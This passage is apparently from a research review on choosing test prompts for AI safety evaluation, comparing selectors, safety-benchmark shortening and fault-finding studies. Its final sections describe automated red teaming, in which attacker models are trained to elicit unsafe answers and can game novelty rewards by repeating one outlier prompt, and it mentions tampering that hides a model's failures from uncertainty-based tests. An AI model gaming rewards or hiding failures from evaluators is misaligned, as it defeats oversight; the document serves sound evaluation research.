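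Facility location also reaches small clusters late when the ordinary prompts are spread over many subtopics. Suppose 10,000 ordinary prompts fall into 100 subtopics of 100 prompts each, with a similarity of 0.9 within a subtopic and 0.7 between subtopics. Once the suite contains one of these prompts, a prompt from a new subtopic adds 20.1 to the objective (0.3 for itself and 0.2 for each of its 99 neighbours). A prompt from a cluster of ten failures, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0 to all other prompts, adds only 9.1. Facility location therefore covers all 100 subtopics first, and the suite needs 101 prompts to include a failure.

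The greedy k-centre rule starts with any prompt and then always adds the one farthest from the suite so far. The goal is to leave no prompt far from the suite, and the largest distance from any prompt to its nearest chosen prompt is at most twice the minimum possible for a suite of that size. The rule picks isolated prompts early, whether or not they are useful. Greedy DPP selection also favours isolated prompts, but it skips a prompt that only mixes two topics already in the suite. The k-centre rule can still pick such a prompt because it uses only the distance to the nearest chosen prompt.

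Clustering usually means k-means, which divides the pool into k groups to minimize the total squared distance between prompts and their group's average. The prompt nearest each average then goes into the suite. An isolated prompt is often left out because it ends up in a larger group, far from the average. Giving it its own group would reduce the total by roughly D², where D is its distance from that average. Splitting a dense group of 1,000 prompts reduces the total by twice as much if it lowers each prompt's squared distance by only D²/500.

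Independent-set selection links any two prompts whose distance is below a threshold, then looks for the largest set that contains no linked pair. A largest set always includes every prompt with no links, because adding a missing one would make the set larger. However, the threshold determines the size of the suite. In the pool with 1,000 junk prompts, the suite would have 1,002 prompts, including all the junk.

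### A comparison across 35 benchmarks

Yao and colleagues compared these selectors, except independent sets, with greedy DPP selection and random choice on their pool of 61,498 prompts. The 35 benchmarks cover agentic tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. The researchers collected results from 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used a statistical model to fill in the missing 4.3%. The main selectors did not use these results, only embeddings of each prompt's text, together with its reference answer or scoring information where available. The researchers tuned the selectors' settings on 12 models and tested the suites on the other six, repeating this three times with different groups.

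Yao and colleagues estimated a model's score on each benchmark using the selected prompts from that benchmark, and ignored benchmarks with no selected prompts. The capability error is the relative difference between the estimated and true scores in each of the five categories, averaged over categories and models. An error of 0.141 means that estimates were off by an average of 14.1% of the true score. They also measured the error in the overall score, where an overestimate in coding can cancel an underestimate in mathematics.

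| Selector | Capability error, k = 80 | k = 120 | k = 160 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| Random choice | 0.213 | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| Clustering | 0.254 | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.141 |
| k-centre | 0.290 | 0.241 | 0.183 | 0.150 |
| DPP, covariance kernel | 0.266 | 0.175 | 0.151 | 0.159 |
| DPP, dot-product kernel | 0.277 | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.227 |
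| DPP, cosine kernel | 0.405 | 0.395 | 0.381 | 0.395 |
| Hardest prompts | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.684 |

Across all budgets from 70 to 200 and both kinds of error, facility location had an average rank of 1.1 (1 is best), the DPP with a covariance kernel 1.8, and clustering 2.4. One method ranks above another only when their error ranges don't overlap.

The best DPP was closer to random choice than these ranks suggest. At k = 80, its capability error was higher than that of random choice. At k = 200, it was lower by 0.015, but the standard errors of the two figures were 0.009 and 0.020, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

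Random choice may also have been a weak baseline. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large collections of multiple-choice questions, make up 42% of the pool, so a uniform draw of 200 prompts takes about 85 from them. It has a 91% chance of taking none from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. Yet the scores weight every covered benchmark equally. A random draw with a quota for each benchmark would probably have done better.

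Facility location had a safeguard against this imbalance. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so a prompt could only represent others from its own benchmark. Facility location still beat random choice at every budget when they removed this safeguard, so the safeguard doesn't explain the whole advantage.

### Why the kernel mattered

The DPPs in the table used the same embeddings and the same greedy method, so the differences between them come from the kernel. The cosine kernel scales every prompt's vector to the same length. The dot-product kernel keeps the lengths from the embedding model, which then act as arbitrary quality scores. The covariance kernel subtracts the average embedding from every prompt's embedding, so each vector represents how a prompt differs from the average, and the most unusual prompts have the longest vectors.

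Yao and colleagues suggest that the other kernels did worse because they relied heavily on a single benchmark. Consistent with this, the cosine kernel's error hardly changed between 80 and 200 prompts, as we would expect if the extra 120 added little information about the capabilities that the suite had covered poorly.

A DPP may select many prompts from a benchmark for reasons unrelated to what the benchmark tests. Tool-use tasks, for instance, can contain long function definitions whose vocabulary changes between tasks. An embedding may represent these as more varied than thousands of exam questions, just as it represents random strings as new kinds of input. The experiments don't establish why subtracting the average embedding helped, so evaluators can't assume that the covariance kernel would be best for a different pool.

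Yao and colleagues also tried embeddings based on model behavior, learned from the pattern of models' results on each prompt. In principle, these should suit safety testing better than embeddings based on wording. With facility location and 80 prompts, the overall error was 0.141, compared with 0.050 for text embeddings. One likely reason is that 18 models provide too little data. When the researchers learned the embeddings from different groups of models, the correlation between the resulting similarities was as low as 0.30 on one benchmark, although it reached 0.92 on others. With 200 prompts, the two kinds of embedding gave about the same capability error.

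DPPs did better in an experiment with far more data, which included results from 5,451 models. The researchers selected whole subjects from the 57 in MMLU and used each model's scores on them to predict its scores on the rest. With one subject, greedy DPP selection explained 53% of the variation, compared with 77% for random choice and 86% for facility location. The DPP's first pick is arbitrary because the kernel gives every subject the same initial value. With 20 subjects, the DPP and facility location both explained about 96%, compared with 92% for random choice.

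### Why the hardest prompts did worst

Yao and colleagues identified the hardest prompts by estimating each prompt's difficulty from the models' results. Models fail most of these prompts, so a suite of them greatly underestimates the models' scores. If a model's true score is 70% and it passes 22% of the hardest prompts, the relative error is 0.69, about the same as in the table. Adding more hard prompts doesn't correct the bias. The hardest prompts also tend to come from one benchmark, which leaves other capabilities unmeasured.

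This result doesn't count against choosing hard prompts to find failures, which worked well in the agent experiments by Asgari and colleagues.

### Random subsets of a single benchmark

Diverse selection helps less within a single benchmark. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tested independent-set selection on four benchmarks, using results from 66 models. They tried 2,558 combinations of benchmark, embedding, distance measure, threshold and solver, and checked whether each resulting subset ranked the models in the same order as the full benchmark.

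Thresholds that linked the closest 10 to 20% of pairs removed 64 to 82% of the prompts, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed at 0.97 to 0.98. When the threshold linked 95% of pairs, about 11 prompts remained and the correlation fell to 0.67.

The table compares the configuration that Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend with 1,000 random subsets of the same size from each benchmark. The random subsets did slightly better on average. The error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on the subset and on the full benchmark.

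| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rank correlation, independent set | Rank correlation, random | Error, independent set | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

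The larger errors occur because the method balances subjects. In one MMLU-Pro subset, the share of mathematics questions fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. The method's subsets were more evenly balanced across subjects than at least 92% of random ones. But the full benchmark isn't balanced, so a balanced subset can give a different average.

Other selectors showed the same pattern. At the recommended threshold, the k-centre rule had an average rank correlation of 0.982, close to the 0.983 for independent sets. A clustering method that picks a typical member of each group reached 0.987, and random choice reached 0.986.

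Diversity may have looked more useful to Yao and colleagues because the two studies weight prompts differently. Yao and colleagues gave equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes, so a suite that neglected the small ones had large errors. Within one benchmark, every prompt has equal weight, so the average of a uniform random sample is already unbiased.

Kjorvezir and colleagues also tested whether models respond alike to prompts that are close in embedding space. They paired each discarded prompt with the nearest one that the method kept, and counted how many of the 66 models had the same outcome on both. On GPQA, outcomes agreed 58.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for control pairs with the same category and similar difficulty. The difference was 0.2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and zero on Omni-MATH.

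The embeddings therefore captured a prompt's subject and something about its difficulty, but almost nothing else about which models would fail. If safety failures followed the same pattern, finding one would help little in finding others, beyond suggesting a general topic to search. But exam questions are limited evidence about safety failures, because models can get them wrong for many unrelated reasons, and unsafe answers may cluster more strongly.

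### Small gains over random choice

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) presents similar evidence from more than 70 benchmarks, including image and agent benchmarks. Most random subsets gave small errors, but a few gave much larger ones. The paper's method, BestRand, keeps the efficiency of random sampling while making large errors less common. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, advises evaluators to sample from a broader range of groups or return to the full benchmark if a selector's subsets are unstable or less accurate than random ones.

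A DPP also made little difference in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, which used greedy selection to choose reference questions. The known weaknesses of cosine similarity are unlikely to explain the small gain, because the kernel was (1 + cosine)². This kernel gives questions whose embeddings point in opposite directions a similarity of zero, and it allows sets with many more questions than the embedding has dimensions.

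The best selector can also depend on the purpose. In *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose small sets of mathematics and science questions to guide a search for better instructions. In this search, a language model repeatedly proposes new instructions, and the scores on the small set determine which ones it builds on. The researchers then tested the best instruction on a full test set.

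Instructions developed with facility location scored 64.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 66.0 for random subsets. When the researchers gave more weight to questions on which the model was unsure, facility location reached 67.1. Taking only the questions on which the model expressed the least confidence gave 67.6. The differences are small and come from a single optimisation method. Still, focusing on difficult questions helped here, but gave the worst results when the goal was to reproduce benchmark scores.

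### Why repulsion can reduce the error of an average

Nearby prompts often give similar results, so a second prompt from the same neighbourhood adds little information. If N results are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/N. Repulsion can make the results negatively correlated, which lowers the variance of their average below σ²/N.

For example, a model might pass every prompt in one half of a pool and fail every prompt in the other. Two prompts drawn independently from the whole pool give an estimated pass rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Drawing one prompt from each half always gives the correct rate, 50%.

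Bardenet and Hardy (2016), in *Monte Carlo with Determinantal Point Processes*, used a DPP to choose N points in a d-dimensional cube and estimated the average of a smooth function from its suitably weighted values at those points. They proved that the variance of this estimate falls in proportion to N^−(1+1/d), compared with N^−1 for independent draws. Ignoring constants, the DPP's variance is N^(−1/d) times that of independent sampling. For 200 points, this gives the following reductions:

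| Dimensions | Reduction in variance | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 73% |
| 5 | 65% | 41% |
| 10 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 23% | 12% |
| 50 | 10% | 5% |
| 768 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The advantage shrinks because 200 points leave wide gaps in a high-dimensional space, so the result at one point reveals little about its surroundings.

Pools of prompts don't meet the conditions of the theorem. It applies to a continuous space and a kernel built from polynomials, but a pool is finite and its kernel usually comes from embeddings. The function must also change smoothly, while the result of a safety test can jump from pass to fail when a few words change. How much an evaluator would gain also depends on the constants, so the table shows only how the benefit declines with dimension.

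Repulsion can help outside these conditions. Tremblay and colleagues found that DPP samples gave better results than independent ones in experiments on k-means clustering and linear regression. But the argument from smoothness applies especially poorly to rare failures. A function that marks such a failure is zero on almost all of the pool and jumps to one in a tiny region, so the failure can't be predicted from the results on surrounding prompts.

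### Shortening safety benchmarks

Designers of exams for people use item response theory to find the questions that best distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this theory to eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 prompts, using answers from up to 192 models. In their formula, the probability that a model gives the desired answer to a prompt is

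P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability on the benchmark, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A prompt's information about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail.

The researchers used this measure to build three fixed tests of 25 prompts each, for traits they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. On models not used to select the prompts, the typical error was 0.047 for refusal strictness, compared with 0.062 for random subsets of the same size. It was 0.041 compared with 0.048 for truthfulness, and 0.065 compared with 0.067 for contextual harm.

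Adaptive tests, which choose each prompt based on the model's earlier answers, were more efficient at very small sizes. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts. Using so few prompts cut the cost of running these benchmarks by 97 to 99%. The advantage faded as the tests grew, and with 50 prompts, random choice matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

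Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues studied how well small subsets of prompts from six safety benchmarks rank models in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. On HarmBench, random subsets did as well as those chosen by other methods. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 prompts, random selection did worse for very small subsets but reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts, fewer than any other method needed.

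A test can rank models well and still leave most risks unexamined. AIR-Bench covers 314 detailed categories of risk, so a test of six prompts omits at least 308 of them. The ranking is accurate because models that are safer in one category tend to be safer in others. A dangerous weakness confined to one category would hardly affect the ranking.

Selecting prompts for their information also disfavors prompts that the model rarely fails. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a prompt that the model is equally likely to pass or fail. For a prompt that it fails only once in 10,000 attempts, P(1 − P) is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. The method would prefer the second prompt only if that prompt separated models more than 50 times as sharply as the first.

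Both teams also removed prompts on which all the models agreed, since these can't help to compare models. This is sensible for ranking, but it discards prompts that every model fails, and those failures may be exactly what developers need to fix. It also discards prompts that every current model passes, though a future model might fail them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they could easily miss occasional failures. They note that a shortened test can reproduce the full benchmark's results without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

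### Matching the average while missing the failures

Even a perfect result in one of these experiments would not show that a selector reaches rare failures. Suppose a model passes 90% of a pool of 60,000 prompts, and six of its failures are catastrophic. A suite of 200 prompts with 180 passes and 20 ordinary failures would have zero measured error because it also has a 90% pass rate, but it would contain none of the catastrophic failures.

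A selector that found all six failures would score almost no better on this measure, and it could score worse if the extra failures pulled its estimate away from the true average. Even facility location, with 200 prompts, had an overall error of 0.053. For a model that scores 90%, that is about 4.8 percentage points, far more than the effect of six failures.

Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that aggressive pruning may remove rare but important capabilities from a benchmark, which would be especially serious in safety-critical evaluation. Measuring this loss requires a different score, namely the share of known failures in the full pool that remain in the suite, with the rare and dangerous ones counted separately.

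## Experiments on finding faults with diverse tests

Software engineers distinguish between a failure (one wrong result) and a fault (the defect that causes it). One fault can cause thousands of failures, so engineers usually judge a test suite by how many distinct faults it reveals. This count is closer to what safety evaluators need than an accurate average, because a developer who has seen one failure learns little from fifty near-copies of it.

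### Counting faults in image classifiers

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) studied whether more diverse image sets reveal more faults in image classifiers. Its diversity measure, called geometric diversity, is the determinant of the matrix of inner products between the images' features, the same kind of determinant that a DPP uses. The features came from VGG-16, a separate classifier trained on millions of photographs, so the measure doesn't require running the model under test.

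The main alternative was neuron coverage, the share of a model's neurons that respond strongly to at least one test. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite runs. The researchers tested neuron coverage and six more elaborate measures of a model's internal activity on six combinations of five models and four public datasets (handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and everyday objects). The models classified 83 to 88% of the test images correctly.

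A neural network has no faulty line of code to point to, so the researchers estimated the number of faults in four steps:

1. They ran the model on all training and test images and collected the ones it misclassified.
2. They described each misclassified image by its VGG-16 features, its true class and the wrong class that the model chose.
3. They compressed these descriptions and ran a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups and labels isolated points as noise.
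4. They counted each group as one fault, which gave 85 to 187 faults per combination.

If each cluster has its own cause, training a model on part of a cluster should fix the rest of that cluster and change little elsewhere. The researchers checked this for the ten largest clusters in each of two models. They added 85% of a cluster's images to the training data and tested the retrained model on the other 15%, which the original model had misclassified. The two retrained models classified 67% and 69% of these images correctly on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. This is good evidence that many image classifier errors cluster by cause, although the improvement in other clusters suggests that the causes overlap.

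For each combination, the researchers then drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's diversity with the number of faults it revealed. Geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with faults in all 30 cases. The seven coverage measures did so in only 18 of 210 cases, and neuron coverage itself did so in two of 30.

The correlations with geometric diversity were modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 on the digits, the clothes and one of the two models for everyday objects. Diversity therefore accounted for about 6 to 15% of the variation in the sets' rankings by faults found. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images, so diverse sets revealed more kinds of error without revealing more errors overall. Since all the sets were random draws, the study doesn't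 show how many faults a set chosen to maximise the determinant would reveal.

Using VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define faults may favour the method, because images far apart in this feature space are more likely to fall into different clusters, whatever caused the errors. To check for this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including the correctly classified ones, for two of the combinations. Sets that covered more of these clusters did not reveal more faults. This weakens the objection, but a stricter test would define faults without using VGG-16.

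A more serious problem for safety evaluators is that the researchers discarded isolated errors, the 3 to 9% of misclassified test images (depending on the combination) that belonged to no cluster. They accept this because they consider it more important to find faults that cause frequent errors. But in a safety evaluation, the most dangerous failure may be one that resembles no other.

Computing geometric diversity took seconds for sets of up to 400 images. Normalized compression distance, which estimates how similar items are from how much smaller they become when compressed together, took about an hour for one set of 100 images. It also hardly changed when the researchers made the sets more varied.

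### What diversity added to uncertainty

In *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), the same group used geometric diversity to choose test images, together with a measure of the model's uncertainty. A classifier gives each class a probability p_i, and the Gini score of an image is

1 − Σ p_i²

The score is 0 when the model is certain of one class and 0.5 when it is evenly split between two. Models are more likely to be wrong when they are uncertain, so testing on images with high scores finds more errors.

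DeepGD looks for a set of images with both a high average Gini score and high geometric diversity. Its genetic algorithm starts with 700 random sets and improves them over 300 rounds. In each round, it combines the most uncertain images from pairs of sets and replaces some images that add little uncertainty or diversity. It then keeps the sets that offer the best trade-offs between the two goals. Finally, it returns the set closest to the highest values reached for each goal.

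The researchers compared DeepGD with nine other methods on the same six combinations of datasets and models. They divided the number of faults found by the largest number a set of that size could reveal, which is the smaller of the set's size and the total number of faults. The table gives averages over the six combinations for DeepGD and six of the other methods.

| Method | What it uses | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
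|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | Gini score and geometric diversity | 47% | 58% | 72% |
| MaxP | Probability of the likeliest class | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| ATS | Uncertainty and variety of the model's outputs | 43% | 54% | 67% |
| DeepGini | Gini score | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| DSA | Distance from the training data in the model's internal activity | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| Neuron coverage | Share of neurons activated | 14% | 24% | 31% |
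| Random choice | Nothing | 12% | 21% | 31% |

Most of the advantage over random choice comes from uncertainty. Choosing 100 images at random revealed 12% of the faults, choosing them by Gini score alone revealed 42%, and adding diversity revealed 47%. The five-point gain may overstate the value of diversity, because MaxP, a simpler measure of uncertainty, reached 44% on its own.

The comparison didn't include a method that used only diversity, so it is unclear how many faults geometric diversity would find on its own. The researchers tried variants of the step that replaces images. When this step ignored diversity, the share of faults found with 100 images fell from 39.6% to 38.0% on clothes and from 59.7% to 52.0% on everyday objects. When it ignored uncertainty instead, the shares were 37.0% and 52.5%. But every variant used both diversity and uncertainty to decide which sets to keep.

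Diversity made the results more dependable. DeepGD was the best or joint best method for every combination and size, while the runner-up varied. DeepGini did particularly badly on one model for handwritten digits, where it found 28% of the faults with 100 images, compared with 42% for DeepGD.

DeepGD took 200 to 850 seconds to choose a set, compared with about five seconds for the methods that used only uncertainty. A greater obstacle for safety evaluators is that DeepGD needs the model's output for every image in the pool, so it reduces labelling but not the number of runs. This matters little for image classifiers, because running them costs much less than paying people to label the images. Evaluators could use the same approach when a language model is cheap to run but experts must grade its answers. It would be of little use for agent tests in which each run costs tens of dollars.

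### The dispute over adaptive random testing

Software engineers were using diversity to choose tests long before these experiments. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) proposed adaptive random testing, which spreads tests apart. In the original version, which Huang and colleagues used in their simulations, the tester generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from the earlier tests.

The method assumes that inputs that cause failures lie close together. If they do, the neighbours of a passing test are more likely to pass too, so the next test should be somewhere else. Chen, Kuo and colleagues review the evidence for this assumption. A 1993 study of control functions for nuclear reactors found that virtually every fault caused failures in one connected region of the input space. A 1996 study described failures that form compact blocks, long strips or scattered points, and argued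 that blocks and strips were much more common than scattered points. But all of this evidence comes from programs with numerical inputs, where nearby numbers usually go through the same calculations.

In early experiments on 12 numerical programs with planted errors, adaptive random testing usually needed 30 to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. Chen and Merkel proved that the largest possible reduction is 50%, so these results were close to the limit. The idea became popular, and *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* covers 140 papers published between 2001 and 2017.

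Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness*, argued that these gains disappear in practice. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial errors. Adaptive random testing was highly inefficient even on trivial programs once they counted the time needed to calculate distances. On a simple program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. They also objected that earlier studies relied on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

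The number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests, so the problem is worse for rare failures, which take more tests to find. With ten candidates per step, a run of n tests takes about 5n² distance calculations. At best, spreading the tests halves the number needed.

| Failure rate | Random tests needed, on average | Spread tests needed | Distance calculations | Calculations per test saved |
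|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 100 | 50 | 12,500 | 250 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 125 million | 25,000 |

Avoiding a test that takes a microsecond isn't worth 25,000 calculations. Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, largely accepted this point. He had co-written one of the criticized studies, in which a version of the method for object-oriented programs needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. He agreed that testers should care about the number of faults found per unit of time, but he objected to using artificial errors, because they tend to resemble typing mistakes more than the mistakes in reasoning that cause important faults. He added that his group had tested real software with real faults.

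To make the method faster, Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, replaced the pairwise distances with a running count of the short sequences that appeared in earlier tests. Computing time then grows in proportion to the number of tests rather than its square. On six web applications, it covered four times as many distinct targets as random testing and 3.5 times as many as the older distance-based method. However, covering more targets doesn't necessarily reveal more faults.

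The objection about computing time matters much less for language models. Comparing two embeddings takes about a microsecond, so even 25,000 comparisons take less time than a typical answer from a language model. But Arcuri and Briand also found that, with a small test suite of fixed size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. Faster computers don't change this result, which the earlier calculation for a grid of 200 tests would also predict.

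### Diverse tests of language-model applications

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried a similar method on prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for a user's input. They tested 46 templates from two collections of reasoning and language tasks on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and each template had a pool of up to 1,000 inputs. The method ordered the inputs by repeatedly choosing one far from those already run.

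The researchers scored each order from 0 to 100, with higher scores for finding failures earlier. A random order scores about 50. Compression distance, which had worked very badly on images, raised the score by 7% on average, or three to four points. Distances between sentence embeddings gave no statistically significant improvement over random order. Results varied widely between tasks, as these examples show.

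| Task | Random order | Compression distance | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Completing brackets | 49.8 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Counting objects | 50.6 | 60.3 | 26.1 |
| Sorting texts into categories | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

Each of the two distances scored below random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. The score of 26.1 for counting objects is especially worrying for anyone who selects by embeddings. It means the failures tended to come late in the order, probably because the failing inputs lay close to others. Yoon and colleagues suggest that testers might learn to predict the best distance for each task, but don't offer a way to do so.

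They also tried ignoring failed tests when measuring distance, so that the search could return to the area around a known failure. With compression distance, this helped on 32 of the 46 tasks, but the average gain was only about 1%. The change should help only if failures tend to lie near other failures, so this result is weak evidence that they do.

These failures were wrong answers to questions with known solutions. The researchers ran each input several times and counted it as a failure only if fewer than half of the answers were correct. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer one time in ten would pass under this rule.

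In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for safety failures using harmful requests. They also tested four in-car assistants, two for navigation and two for controlling functions such as windows and lights. In total, they ran more than a million tests.

Their method describes each prompt by a list of features, such as the type of harm, the politeness of the request and the number of typos. One language model turns the features into a prompt, and another rates how safe the tested model's answer is. An evolutionary search then mixes and alters the features of the prompts that drew the worst answers. The diverse version also rewards prompts that are far from failures already found, and regularly replaces some of the worst-scoring prompts with new ones.

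The ordinary and diverse searches both found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all cases. This is good evidence that these failures cluster, because recombining the features of failing prompts works only if other failing prompts share them. By contrast, Kjorvezir and colleagues found almost no sign that models that fail one exam question also tend to fail others with close embeddings. Models may fail on harmful requests in more regular ways than on exam questions, or the hand-chosen features may capture causes of failure that embeddings miss.

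The diverse search found fewer failures than the ordinary search but covered more types of failure in all five kinds of system: the language models as a group and the four assistants. Generating several replacement prompts and keeping the one farthest from earlier failures gave the best balance. In *STELLAR* (2026), earlier work by the same researchers, random testing occasionally covered as many types as the ordinary search, mainly on weaker models that failed easily. The ordinary search covered the most types on GPT-5 Chat, which is much harder to make fail.

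Sorokin and colleagues ran each method for two hours, but drew the same number of failures from each method's results before counting the types of failure. Their comparison therefore measures how varied a method's failures are, not how many types it finds in two hours. If the ordinary search finds twice as many failures, it could reveal just as many types in total.

Here too, the search and the measure of its success share features. The researchers defined types of failure by clustering embeddings of the prompts and answers, and the diverse search rewards distance between embeddings of prompts. The search could therefore cover more clusters by varying the topic, even if the model failed for the same reason each time. Retraining a model on one cluster and testing it on others, as in the image experiments, would help show whether the types have different causes.

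### How rare the faults were

The image experiments come closest to showing that a selector can reach small failure regions. Across the six combinations, the average fault accounted for 7 to 19 test images, or about 0.07 to 0.14% of the test set. One model for everyday objects had 187 faults in a test set of 10,000 images.

| Images chosen | Share of test set | Faults found by random choice | Faults found by DeepGD |
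|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 14 of 187 | 59 of 187 |
| 300 | 3% | 41 of 187 | 110 of 187 |
| 500 | 5% | 62 of 187 | 132 of 187 |

A region of about one in 1,000 inputs can therefore be reached when evaluators can run the model on the whole pool and its uncertainty helps predict its errors. But these suites were a larger share of the pool than 200 prompts out of 60,000, which is 0.3%. The model also misclassified 17% of all images, so there were many faults to find, and each one DeepGD found counted toward its score. A safety evaluator may be looking for one particular fault in a model that almost never fails.

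Uncertainty may also be a poor guide to dangerous answers. An image classifier that confuses a cat with a dog often gives both a high probability, which shows up as uncertainty. But in the earlier router example, a chatbot that misses the sign of psychosis altogether may answer with low uncertainty, so an uncertainty score would not pick out the prompt.

None of these experiments involved an opponent who knew how the tests were chosen. Someone who tampers with a model's training could make the model confident on the inputs where it fails, so a method like DeepGD would not select them.

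## Experiments on diversity in red-teaming language models

A selection method can only choose prompts that are already in the pool, but automated red teaming generates new ones. One language model (the attacker) writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and another model usually judges whether each answer is unsafe. Developers can repeat this many thousands of times, so it could find failures that no existing collection of prompts would reveal. But the attacker often finds one kind of prompt that works and keeps producing it.

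### Why automated searches collapse

Developers often train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is 1 for every successful attack and 0 for every failed one, an attacker that sends one successful prompt a thousand times scores as well as one that sends a thousand different successful prompts.

In a common version, called group relative policy optimisation, the attacker writes several prompts for the same goal. The training method then compares each prompt's reward r with those of the whole group:

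advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one prompt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9, while each failure has an advantage of −0.26. The attacker therefore shifts strongly towards the first prompt that works. Once all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so training does not push the attacker to try different prompts.

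Casper and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they trained an attacker without a reward for diversity, 61 of 100 prompts sampled from it were identical.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found a more gradual loss of diversity over three runs in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between attacks on the same request. This distance fell by 37 to 39% by the end of training. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58 and 85%.

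In two of the runs, the distance rose to as much as 1.66 times its starting value before it fell, so a shorter experiment could have missed the collapse. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, between 28 and 32%.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks automatically into seven families of technique. In one run, a single family accounted for 79% of the successes. In another, the largest family accounted for only 32% and the mix of families stayed about as varied as before, although the embeddings had become closer together by just as much. A search can therefore become less diverse in its embeddings without becoming less diverse in its techniques. The family labels are rough, because they come from the same embedding model as the distances and each attack gets only one label,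 even if it combines several techniques.

A higher success rate does not always mean less diverse attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best of the trained models. But among the trained models, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many published attack methods, likewise finds no fixed relationship. One method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, while a much more diverse method succeeded 11.0% of the time.

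### Rewarding distance between prompts

The simplest remedy is to reward the attacker for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. Researchers often measure the difference by counting shared words. The main diversity score in *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, is 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the prompts share. Others measure distances between embeddings.

An earlier method rewarded each prompt for its average distance from all previous ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, found that this lets the attacker keep collecting the reward for novelty by repeating the same outlier. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and then finds one with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. If the reward is 1 minus the average similarity, this prompt earns 0.9. After 100 copies, the average similarity has risen only to 0.109, so another copy still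 earns 0.891.

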